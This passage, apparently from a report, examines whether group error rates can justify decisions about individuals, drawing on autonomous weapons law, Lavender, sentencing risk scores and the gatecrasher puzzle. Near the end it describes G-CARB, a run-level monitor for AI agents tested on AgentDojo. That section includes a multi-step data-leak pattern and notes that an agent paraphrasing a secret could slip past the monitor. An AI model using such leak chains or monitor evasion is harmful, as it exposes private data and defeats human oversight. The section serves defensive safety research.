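- The weapon can make the judgment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that present AI systems are not up to it.
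- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This asks less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful, and avoiding all damage to civilian objects would still be difficult.

The 99 percent figure for Trumbull's drone doesn't help with any of these, because the tests measured whether the drone recognises vehicles, not whether it detects people standing beside them.

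The United States and Britain accept human judgment exercised well before the strike. An American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trumbull's commander exercises that judgment by choosing the hours of flight and the areas to avoid. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate" human involvement, which can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand.

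This approach suits weapons that work too fast for anyone to approve each strike, but it doesn't establish how long an advance judgment remains valid. A commander may correctly judge at noon that a road is empty of civilians, but refugees could be on it by one o'clock. Sari cites a 2021 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that treated as open both how long such a judgment remains valid and whether attackers must keep it up to date after activating the weapon.

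### Mistaken strikes as a cost to weigh

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that much of the criticism of autonomous weapons is misdirected because the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons. In his view, a tendency to make certain mistakes does not make a weapon unlawful. His example is anti-tank weapons that search for vehicles by sound or vibration and might therefore attack heavy construction machinery.

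According to Wood, the lawfulness of using such a weapon near a building site depends on the circumstances. The attacker has to consider how likely the weapon is to hit civilian machinery, whether another weapon would be more discriminating, and how important the enemy tanks are. If destroying them is critical and no better weapon is available, the attack may be lawful despite a real risk to the construction crew.

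In one of its examples, the ICRC calls an attack indiscriminate if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon, whereas Wood would weigh the danger to those vehicles against the military gain. In the town, Wood's approach would mean asking whether destroying about 10 armoured vehicles could justify hitting about 5 school buses.

That comparison fits poorly because the proportionality rule concerns incidental harm, such as the death of a passer-by near a tank. When the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, it aims at the bus. The law can excuse a reasonable mistake about a target, but before launching, this commander already expects about five such mistakes. The better view is that such a prediction shows a need for more precautions or a different weapon before anyone weighs the remaining expected harm against the military advantage. Wood's approach also considers precautions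 and the choice of weapon.

The law's expectations of attackers depend on the information they can get. Wood applies this to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting affect what their users can be expected to know. If he is right, no single error rate could be the legal standard for all autonomous weapons. He adds that a weapon's limitations do not excuse its users, who must consider them when deciding where and when to use it.

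### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

How much an attacker can settle in advance also depends on what the weapon senses. Sari compares two arrangements based on real Israeli weapons. One uses the Harpy, a drone that attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, its operators choose an area for it to patrol and load a library of radar signals from known hostile systems. If the Harpy detects emissions that match the library, it dives at the radar, but it abandons the attack if the radar switches off before impact.

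The Harpy's operators don't need to know where any radar is, but they have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The Harpy then recognises its target by the signal that marks it as one of those radars. Tests of the Harpy can therefore measure something very close to whether it correctly identifies military objectives, as the law requires.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera. Its manufacturer describes software that learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then recognises it as the bomb approaches. In ordinary use, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a similar weapon with more freedom, sent to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It would classify the objects it detects, rank the targets in order of attack and track each one until impact.

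This weapon would rely on features that self-propelled guns usually have, such as a long barrel on a tracked vehicle. These features are proxies, because a vehicle's shape doesn't make it a lawful target, and a crane seen from above might look similar. If software learned the features, the operators may not know which ones it uses. They can still decide in advance that enemy artillery is a lawful target, but more of the verification depends on how reliably appearance identifies a self-propelled gun in the place where the weapon is used.

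Suppose each weapon wrongly matches 1 percent of the other objects its sensor detects. The expected number of wrong matches is 0.03 if the Harpy's area contains 3 other radars, and 5 if the camera-guided weapon detects 500 lorries, cranes and tractors. The Harpy's operators could also list and check those 3 radars before launch, which would be much harder with 500 vehicles.

Sari points out two further differences. The Harpy strikes as soon as it confirms a match, while the other weapon has to keep tracking its chosen vehicle through traffic without switching to another. And if the software keeps adjusting what it counts as a target by itself, it may change the class of targets the operators approved.

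Even the radar signal that a Harpy detects gives an attacker only part of the information the law requires. A hostile radar emits the same signal next to a hospital as in an empty field. Another country's ship might carry the same model of radar, or the enemy might imitate the signal to draw an attack. The operators have to use what they know about the area to account for these possibilities.

### Approving a weapon and approving an attack

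Long before any attack, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon is unlawful if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC adds that an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances.

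Test statistics are best suited to weapons review, because reviewers need to know how a type of weapon will perform over many uses, and a bound on its average error rate is evidence of that. If an army plans to use Trumbull's drone only against armoured columns in open country, the tests would support approval. If it also expects to use the drone in towns by day, the reviewers should reject the drone or attach conditions, such as the ones Trumbull proposes.

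The reviewers can also demand better evidence. To establish with 95 percent confidence that the drone misidentifies fewer than one bus in 1,000, the testers would have to show it about 3,000 buses, and it would have to make no mistakes. They would also need to choose buses, weather and roads like those the drone will meet.

For the ICRC, good test results would not be enough if a weapon's users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do. It considers using such a weapon comparable to firing blindly, and the weapon itself unlawful. One of the main attractions of conformal methods is that their guarantees hold for any model, including one that nobody understands. An army could therefore use them to prove that such a weapon has a low average error rate, but the ICRC would still consider it unlawful.

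A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. Rifles are lawful weapons, but soldiers have to decide each time they fire whether the person in front of them is a lawful target. The ICRC makes the same distinction when it says that the rule against indiscriminate attacks concerns the circumstances of each attack, whatever reviewers concluded about the weapon. If reviewers approve Trumbull's drone for open country, the commander still has to check whether a school bus route now crosses it.

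### The disputed accounts of Lavender

According to press reports, the Israeli army replaced most individual checking with a check on a sample during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Officers approved the targets and other forces carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon.

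The journalist, Yuval Abraham, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said that staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found it correct in about 90 percent of cases, and that the army then authorised wide use of its lists. Officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

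The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

If the officers' account is accurate, the sample was reasonable evidence about the list as a whole. With 300 people in the sample, the true accuracy would probably lie between about 86 and 93 percent. But roughly 100 of every 1,000 people on the list would have been marked wrongly, and the sample could not identify them. The accuracy figure also covered only whether someone belonged to an armed group, not who else might be in the building.

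The officers already had a name in front of them, so the timing problem that arises with the Harpy does not excuse this procedure. They had to do everything feasible to verify the name. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 names take one officer less than six hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 20 officers a little over eight hours. An army might lack the staff or face an urgent threat, but it would have to show that more checking was not feasible, and it could not do so by citing 90 percent accuracy. If the army's account is true, analysts did examine each person, and they could properly have used an accuracy figure to help decide how far to trust the database.

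### The UN negotiating text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon. Since 2024, an expert group chaired by the Netherlands has worked on a draft known as the "rolling text". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records growing support for using the draft as a basis for negotiations.

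Sari analyses the draft of 5 June 2026. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the usual one, but it expressly excludes weapons whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. The draft requires armies to follow the law when they use autonomous weapons, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It calls for human judgment and control, but not constant direct control, and doesn't allow responsibility to pass to a machine.

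The June draft does not resolve the dispute over timing. One paragraph calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari finds this ambiguous, because it could mean that a human must make every legal assessment, as the ICRC argues, or only that a human must answer for assessments that a machine helps to make. The draft also calls for critical functions to be "adequately" predictable and reliable, but does not specify how low the error rate must be, or in what conditions.

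On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed on a text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public and that the campaign Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the final report of the talks did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

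The next step was to agree on a mandate. Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

But decisions under the Convention require consensus, and the review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether to make it legally binding only after the group finishes drafting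 in 2028.

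## When figures about a group are used to decide about one person

Outside war, too, judges have ruled on how far officials may rely on figures about a group when deciding about one person. The people in these cases stood to lose disability benefits, years of freedom or the privacy of a truck. The rulings differ, partly because officials used the figures for different purposes.

### Choosing a procedure by its error rate

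The best legal support for relying on averages is *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court ruling on disability benefits. A state agency had concluded that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing only afterwards, but he argued that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures, entitled him to one first.

The Court weighed what a claimant stands to lose, the risk of losing it by mistake, how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what they would cost the government. The majority wrote that the rules of due process depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Most disability decisions relied on medical reports, which doctors can present as well on paper as in person. Welfare decisions more often depended on whether an official believed the claimant, and in an earlier case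 the Court had required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare. For disability benefits, it held that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, even if an occasional claimant would have done better by speaking beforehand.

An agency that uses software to stop benefits could rely on this ruling. A proved limit on the rate of wrongful terminations is direct evidence about the risk of error, and probably better evidence than the Court had. The two sides cited reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 percent for the same process. The high figure was the share of appeals that succeeded at one late stage. The low figure was reversals as a share of all denials, and it left out mistakes the agency corrected at the first review. This is the reference class problem again, since each side could pick the group of cases that suited it.

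The Court treated these rates as relevant but not controlling. Claimants could submit new evidence when they appealed, so a reversal did not always mean the agency had misjudged the original file. The rates also left out people who wrongly lost benefits but never appealed.

The majority used the average risk of error only to choose a procedure, and that procedure still treated each claimant individually. A doctor and a specialist in disability assessment examined each file. The agency told claimants why it proposed to stop their benefits, let their representatives see the evidence and invited a written reply. Those who lost could later have a full hearing and go to court, and they received the missed benefits if they won. So the ruling allows an agency to cite averages to justify giving everyone a file review instead of a hearing before termination, but it doesn't support dropping the file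 review as well.

The wait for a decision after a hearing usually exceeded a year. The majority reasoned that disabled workers are likely to be less needy than people on welfare, which is a generalisation about a group. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

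### Risk scores in sentencing

Courts rely less on generalisations when a person's life or freedom is at stake. In 1976, the Supreme Court ruled that a death sentence may not follow automatically from the crime (Cen and Raghavan, 2022, *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*). Whoever imposes the sentence must consider the individual offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the offence.

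Forty years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) dealt with a computer-generated risk score. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a defendant's record and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored high on all three scales. The trial judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

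Loomis argued that his sentence was based on group data, although the law entitled him to an individual one. The Wisconsin judges ruled against him, but they accepted much of his description of COMPAS. The COMPAS guide for practitioners describes risk assessment as predicting group behaviour. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances that the tool does not take into account.

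The court therefore allowed the scores only within limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may consider them when deciding whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but they may not determine that decision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must carry written cautions, including one that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

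These limits leave the score with an odd role, because the judge does not need it when the other reasons are enough to support the sentence, and when it tips a close case, it has determined the outcome, whatever else the judge writes. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. That reading was generous, since he had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The requirement to give an independent reason may not restrain judges much, because a long criminal record will nearly always supply one.

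Cen and Raghavan also criticise the ruling. They argue that because the court relied on accuracy, it did not seriously consider whether an aggregate measure suited Loomis's case. They add that general warnings don't help a judge work out how much to discount a particular score.

Courts in Indiana disagreed about whether such scores belong in sentencing. In the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *Randell R. Rhodes, Jr. vs. State of Indiana* (2008), a trial judge had counted a defendant's score on the LSI-R, a 54-item risk assessment, as a reason for a harsher sentence. The appeal judges called this improper as a matter of law. In their view, a sum of numbers cannot replace a thoughtful evaluation of the evidence, and using one undercuts the judge's duty to craft an individual sentence. They also objected that the score counted the defendant's criminal history, education and employment a second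 time, since the judge had already considered them. They upheld his 30-year sentence for dealing in cocaine because the remaining reasons were enough.

The Indiana Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), citing research showing that risk tools predict reoffending better than officers' clinical judgment. On this view, a score can give a judge more information about the individual. Judges may use scores to decide whether to suspend a sentence, what treatment to order and how to design probation. But a score does not count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, and judges may not use it to set the overall length of the sentence.

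The rule applies whether a score would help or hurt the defendant. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a case decided the same day as Malenchik's, in which a man convicted of child molesting wanted his relatively low score to count in his favour. The court referred him to its ruling in Malenchik's case.

Greater accuracy would not remove the limit on using risk scores to set sentence length, because even a score with no errors would settle only part of what the judge has to decide. The LSI-R's manual states that the tool was not designed to help establish a just penalty. The Wisconsin judges noted that sentences also serve to punish and deter, and a forecast of reoffending does not show how much punishment someone deserves.

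### Evidence from the right group

Before deciding whether a group figure may be used to judge a person, a court can ask whether the group resembles that person. That was the issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The prison service had used five psychological and statistical tools to assess Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner from the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. According to Law Times' *Supreme court*, Ewert argued that developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed the tools were valid for Indigenous people.

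The service must by statute take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The judges held that this rule covers the tools' results, and Law Times reports that they declared the service in breach of its duty. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language *Case in Brief* (2018), the service must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. Ewert did not have to prove that any tool had misjudged him. The service had relied on the tools despite long-standing concerns, without doing enough to check whether those concerns were justified.

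Wisconsin had a milder version of the same problem. COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on people in Wisconsin. The judges allowed courts to keep using COMPAS but required a warning. Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process, whereas Ewert won under a statute about accurate information.

A population-level guarantee can contribute a good deal to meeting a duty like the one in Ewert's case, because that duty concerns the quality of the tool. An overall limit on errors would not be enough, because it could hide failures among Indigenous prisoners, just as a good average across all patients can hide failures among Black patients. A separate limit for Indigenous prisoners, calibrated on enough of their cases, would be much better evidence. Even then, Ewert's score would depend on how other people with similar answers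 had behaved, which is what Loomis complained about.

### A detection dog's alert

Police dogs make mistakes too, and their handlers have records of how often. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* describes a case in which a Florida officer stopped a truck whose driver, Clayton Harris, looked nervous and had an open can of beer. A drug dog alerted to the truck, and the officer searched it. Florida's highest court held that prosecutors must always produce a log of the dog's performance in the field, including its false alerts.

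The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). To search a vehicle, police need only a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, and in its opinion, available on FindLaw, the Court rejected any strict checklist for establishing that probability. According to the ABA Journal's *Drug dog's sniff was 'up to snuff'*, certification by a genuine organisation or a completed training programme can show that a dog is reliable, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The driver can challenge the evidence of reliability, and the judge then considers all the facts surrounding the alert.

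Aldo alerted in response to this truck. His training record, which summarized many other searches, helped the judges decide how much weight to give that alert.

A low error rate alone does not make an alert useful. A dog that alerts at random to one truck in 100 will wrongly flag only 1 percent of innocent drivers, but its alerts are useless because they are just as likely at an empty truck as at one full of drugs. The phone agent's guard with random scores has the same defect.

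### The gatecrasher puzzle

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced a thought experiment in which the group figure is the only evidence. Later writers have varied the numbers. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but the organiser sold only 10 tickets, so 990 people got in without paying. Nobody kept a ticket, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organiser picks one spectator at random and sues him for the $20 admission.

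The probability that this spectator did not pay is 990 / 1,000, or 99 percent. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than false, which is also Norway's standard for military targets. By that standard the organiser should win easily, but most people think a verdict against this man on this evidence alone would be wrong.

The same evidence applies to every other spectator, so the organiser could sue all 1,000 and win each time. He would collect $20,000, although the gatecrashers owe him only $19,800. The other $200 would come from the ten people who had already paid.

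Suppose instead that half the spectators paid, and a security guard testifies that she saw the defendant climb the fence. If she is right nine times in ten, both about people who climbed and about people who didn't, the probability that he did not pay is 90 percent. A verdict against him is then ten times as likely to be mistaken as the one based on the head count. Many people would still accept the guard's word and reject the head count, so they must care about something besides probability.

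Some philosophers and lawyers think these people are wrong. If the court rules against all 1,000 spectators, it makes 10 mistakes, and if it rules for all of them, it makes 990. Anyone who wants the fewest mistakes should accept the head count. On this view, an agency with a proved error rate of 1 percent needs nothing further to decide about one person, unless a better method is available. Those who disagree have to explain what the guard's testimony provides that the head count doesn't, and why that justifies the extra mistakes.

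### What the head count lacks

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the head count lacks a causal link to the defendant in particular. By contrast, if he climbed the fence, his climbing caused the guard to see him and testify. Thomson thought that without such a link, a correct verdict is a matter of luck, and that a court should not make people pay on that basis.

One objection is that a guilty defendant helped cause the head count, since he was one of the 990. Thomson's defenders can reply that without him the figure would have been 989, and the case against him would have looked almost the same. It is harder to explain why a causal link should matter when evidence with that link is more likely than statistical evidence to mislead the court.

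On Thomson's account, an agency could not stop a claimant's benefits just because 99 percent of its terminations are correct. It would need evidence that traces back to this claimant, such as a wage report from an employer. Software that reads the report may have the right kind of link to the claimant, but that depends on how the software reached its output, which can't be determined from the error rate.

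David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different explanation in 2012, based on *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the defendant had paid, the guard would probably not have testified that she saw him climb the fence, but the head count would have been almost the same.

They then argued that courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives. Suppose everyone knows that the organiser will sue all the spectators and win. Someone who buys a ticket pays $20 at the gate and another $20 in court, while someone who climbs the fence pays only the $20 in court. A legal system that accepted the head count as proof would give people a reason not to buy tickets.

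This explains part of the intuition, but perhaps not all of it. If a court used a head count only once, for an event long past, the effect on anyone's behaviour would be negligible, yet the verdict would seem just as wrong. It also seems wrong to stop a person's disability payments because most people on the same list have recovered, even though people don't become disabled in response to incentives.

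One can also test a system's output for sensitivity by changing a fact about the person and seeing whether the output changes. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving people a right to do this with systems that have decided against them. An applicant refused a loan could submit altered details and see what changes the result. Stewart contrasts this with audits, which examine a system's performance over a whole population.

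A study of 168 legal cases gives the proposal some support. Among the resolved cases, people who got at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who got none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it does not show that access causes success.

Changing the inputs can show whether a system responds to a person's record, but the record may be wrong. If an employer mistakenly reports someone else's wages under a claimant's name, the system will respond to a job the claimant never had. Someone also has to check the record against the facts.

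Martin Smith's explanation is that the head count doesn't give the claim *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given the evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the guard testified against the defendant but he had paid, her error would need an explanation, such as that the light was poor, she confused him with someone else, or she lied. If the head count were the only evidence and he had paid, nothing would need explaining, because he would be one of the ten people who paid.

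A claimant whose termination was an error under a known error rate is like one of the ten honest spectators. When an agency expects 1 percent of its terminations to be wrong, a wrong one needs no special explanation. If the agency had instead relied on a wage report and the claimant had not worked, something such as a clerical error would have to explain the mistake, and both sides could look for it.

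DNA evidence is a problem for Smith's account. Suppose police search a database and find a man whose DNA matches a sample from the crime scene, and an innocent person has a one in 10 billion chance of matching. If he is innocent, the match could be a coincidence, which seems to need no more explanation than a lottery win. On Smith's account, the match therefore seems to count for less than the word of a guard who is wrong one time in ten, and few courts would agree.

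### Whether all evidence is general

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer denies that there are two kinds of evidence here. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, explains his argument with the example of an employer that rejects smokers because they are, on average, less productive. This seems unfair to a hard-working smoker. But an employer that tests applicants instead still has to generalise from test scores to job performance, and some people who do badly on the test would have done the job well. The test is more precise than the rule about smokers, but both are generalisations.

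The same is true of the guard at the rodeo. The court believes her because people with good eyesight are usually right at that distance and in that light. If Schauer is correct, the objection to the head count can't simply be that it relies on a generalization.

His argument works well against the common complaint that software, by design, fails to treat people as individuals. Binns notes that a deterministic model seems to fail in this way because it gives the same output for any two people with the same attributes, but a fair-minded official would also treat two identical files alike.

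It works less well against Thomson, Enoch and his colleagues, or Smith. They can agree that the court's trust in the guard rests on a generalisation about witnesses, but her testimony, unlike the head count, still depends on what she saw this man do. The US Supreme Court relied on general facts about Aldo's training, but it used them to interpret what happened at one truck.

Schauer's view does not excuse every decision based on an average either. As Binns explains, whether a generalisation is acceptable on this view depends on who is wrongly judged and how many they are, weighed against the burden of being more accurate. Suppose the rodeo had stamped the hand of everyone who paid. The organiser could then check a hand in seconds, and even someone who thinks all evidence is general should object if he sued on the head count without checking. The same objection applies to an agency that could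 rule out most mistakes with one phone call but doesn't make it. The philosophers disagree most about cases where no further check is possible.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right based on this concern for the individual. Every rule learned from data is wrong for some people, and usually nobody can tell in advance who they are. They therefore argue that a decision-maker should not presume a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before harming someone based on the rule, the decision-maker must take due care to rule out the possibility that this person is an exception. The greater the potential harm, the more care this requires.

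They ask for three things to be considered:

- **Individualisation** is the extent to which the rule takes account of relevant facts about the person. A judge can consider a new fact, such as a defendant's volunteer work, but most software can use only the kinds of information in its training data.
- **Uncertainty** remains even when the rule uses every available fact. More information can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but some outcomes are unpredictable at the time of the decision.
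- **Harm** determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. If the stakes are high and the uncertainty is too great, the decision-maker should choose the less harmful option.

Their extreme example is a proposal to confine a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Even if the model used everything known when the child is born, the confinement would be unjustifiable, because so much of what shapes a life has yet to happen.

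A decision can violate this right without being mistaken. If an official sentences people by flipping a coin, some of them will get the sentence they should have had, but they can still object to how it was chosen. A careful decision can also turn out to be wrong without violating the right. The right is close to an obligation of conduct, and a person can invoke it even where nobody will ever know whether the decision was correct, as when a defendant is refused bail and can't prove that they would have come to court.

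Cen and Raghavan think exceptions deserve more attention when software makes decisions, partly because many organisations can use the same software. A job applicant whom one employer misjudges may impress the next. If both use the same program, it will probably misjudge her again.

They would also shift the burden of proof. At present, people who challenge a data-driven decision often have to argue against evidence that the system performs well on average. Under the proposed right, the decision-maker would have to justify the rule before using it. A later challenger would start by showing that this justification was inadequate. The decision-maker could reply that a better procedure would cost too much or harm others disproportionately, and the challenger could then propose one that avoids those problems.

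The proposal leaves some hard questions open. Cen and Raghavan refer to other work for ways to measure harm, and they give no figure for how confident a decision-maker must be. The less harmful option isn't always obvious either, since releasing a defendant is better for the defendant but may be worse for someone the defendant has threatened.

Stopping disability benefits can do serious harm, as the Eldridges found. A proved limit of 1 percent on wrongful terminations would help to show that an agency's system is generally sound, but it would not establish that the system suits the claimant whose payments are about to end. Calibration cases can't provide a useful guarantee for every claimant without further assumptions, so the agency has to look at the claimant's own circumstances. It could write to ask whether the claimant has gone back to work, and read the answer before stopping the payments.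 If the system only chose who received a reminder to update their address, a cursory look at each person's circumstances would be enough, and the agency could otherwise rely on the average error rate.

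## How small risks add up over many decisions

An agency whose decisions to stop disability payments are wrong 1 percent of the time may look careful in any single case, but it makes thousands of these decisions. If its errors are independent, meaning that one error does not change the chance of another, the chance that 100 decisions are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one wrongful termination is therefore about 63 percent. Over 1,000 decisions, that chance rises to 99.996 percent, and the expected number of wrongful terminations is 10.

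Risks also add up for one person. If the agency reviews a claimant every year, and each review carries an independent 1 percent risk of wrongly ending the payments, the chance that this happens at least once in 30 years is 26 percent.

The agency could try to make even one error unlikely over 1,000 decisions by limiting the risk of error in each decision to one in 100,000. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, so it would be at most 1 percent. But conformal risk control would need at least 99,999 labelled cases to set a threshold that meets the per-decision limit.

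### Errors with a shared cause

In each row of this table, software makes 1,000 decisions with an average error rate of 1 percent. The expected number of errors is 10 whether or not the errors are independent, but their pattern can be very different.

| Source of the errors | Expected errors | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 1,000 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated slips | 10 | 99.996% | Practically zero |
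| A fault that misjudges everyone who has changed their surname (1% of claimants) | 10 | 99.996% | Practically zero |
| A 1% chance that a faulty update makes every decision wrong | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Unrelated slips and the surname fault produce the same total number of errors but spread them differently among claimants. Over 30 yearly reviews, unrelated slips would harm about a quarter of claimants at least once, while the surname fault would harm the same 1 percent at every review.

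With the risky update, the agency has a 99 percent chance of making no errors and a 1 percent chance of getting all 1,000 decisions wrong. If it cared only about its chance of making no errors, it would prefer the risky update.

A bound on the average error rate permits all three patterns. Copies of one AI agent are especially likely to share errors because they run the same model with the same threshold. If the calibration set happened to produce a threshold that is too loose, every copy uses it.

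### Harm that no single step reveals

The steps of an agent run also depend on each other. In an example from Yu and colleagues, who developed G-CARB, an agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. A guard that checks each step separately may flag none of them.

Even a guard that recognises the email as harmful can meet a limit on the average rate of harmful steps while many runs go wrong. Suppose every run has 20 steps, and 20 percent of runs end by leaking private data. If all other steps are harmless, the average rate of harmful steps is only 1 percent.

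G-CARB therefore treats a whole run as one case. Before calibration, the designers define which events count as harm, such as a private marker appearing in an outgoing message. They replay recorded runs, stopping each just before the first action whose risk score is above a given threshold. The loss is 1 if any harm occurred before that point and 0 otherwise. The usual calculation gives the highest threshold that keeps the expected loss within budget. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the theorem requires only that the runs be exchangeable.

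The monitor that scores each action also needs a record of what came before it. Suppose a quarter of outgoing emails are leaks that look just like harmless emails when viewed alone. To let leaks through in at most 10 percent of cases, a monitor given only the email can pass at most 40 percent of the leaks. Since it can't distinguish leaks from harmless emails, it must also block at least 60 percent of the harmless ones. G-CARB traces data from private sources to the proposed action and gives the monitor only the connected records.

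Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, the benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, with 984 recorded runs from each of two Qwen language models. They split the runs at random into calibration and test halves 200 times. For comparison, they also calibrated a guard on the rate of harmful steps:

| Model | Budget | Average rate of harmful steps | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
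| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% |

Without any guard, harm occurred in 13.3 percent of Qwen2.5's runs and 22.5 percent of Qwen3's. So in three of the four tests, the step-by-step guard met its budget without making the runs safer. It also had access to less of each run than G-CARB's monitor did, so the choice of what to count may not explain the whole difference.

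With a 5 percent budget on whole runs, G-CARB reduced the share of runs with harm to 3.5 percent for Qwen2.5 and 4.1 percent for Qwen3. But Qwen2.5 completed only about 17 percent of its tasks with a monitor of this kind, compared with 43.6 percent without a guard, and the monitor stopped nearly all of Qwen3's runs.

Tracing the data did not clearly help on AgentDojo, since randomly selecting the same number of earlier records worked about as well. It did help on a set of 80 constructed leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. Every monitor stopped all the leaks, but one that saw the full history also stopped a third of the harmless runs, while G-CARB stopped none of them. When Yu and colleagues removed both the tracking information and the exact copied text, G-CARB missed every leak, so an agent that paraphrases a secret could get past it.

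Even if the risk in each run is limited, it adds up over many runs. If each run is allowed a 5 percent chance of causing harm, we can expect up to 5 harmful runs in every 100. Designers have to decide what counts as one case, much as lawyers have to decide whether to judge an attack strike by strike or as a whole.

### Two permitted acts that make a forbidden pair

Some moral theories absolutely prohibit certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits. People who accept such a prohibition are often unsure whether an act would violate it. They can do almost nothing if they avoid every act that might, but the prohibition will hardly ever apply if they avoid only certain violations. An obvious compromise is to permit an act when the risk of a violation is below some threshold and the benefits are large enough.

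*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) argues against this compromise. In its example, as Tarsney recounts it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Your moral theory requires you to shoot a skier who is acting deliberately but forbids you to shoot one who is doing it by accident, and you can't be sure which is true of either skier.

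Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and each skier independently has an 8 percent chance of being innocent. The risk of each shot is below the threshold, so you should take it. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6 percent, so shooting both carries a 15.4 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is above the threshold. Under the theory, you should take each shot considered alone, but you should not take both.

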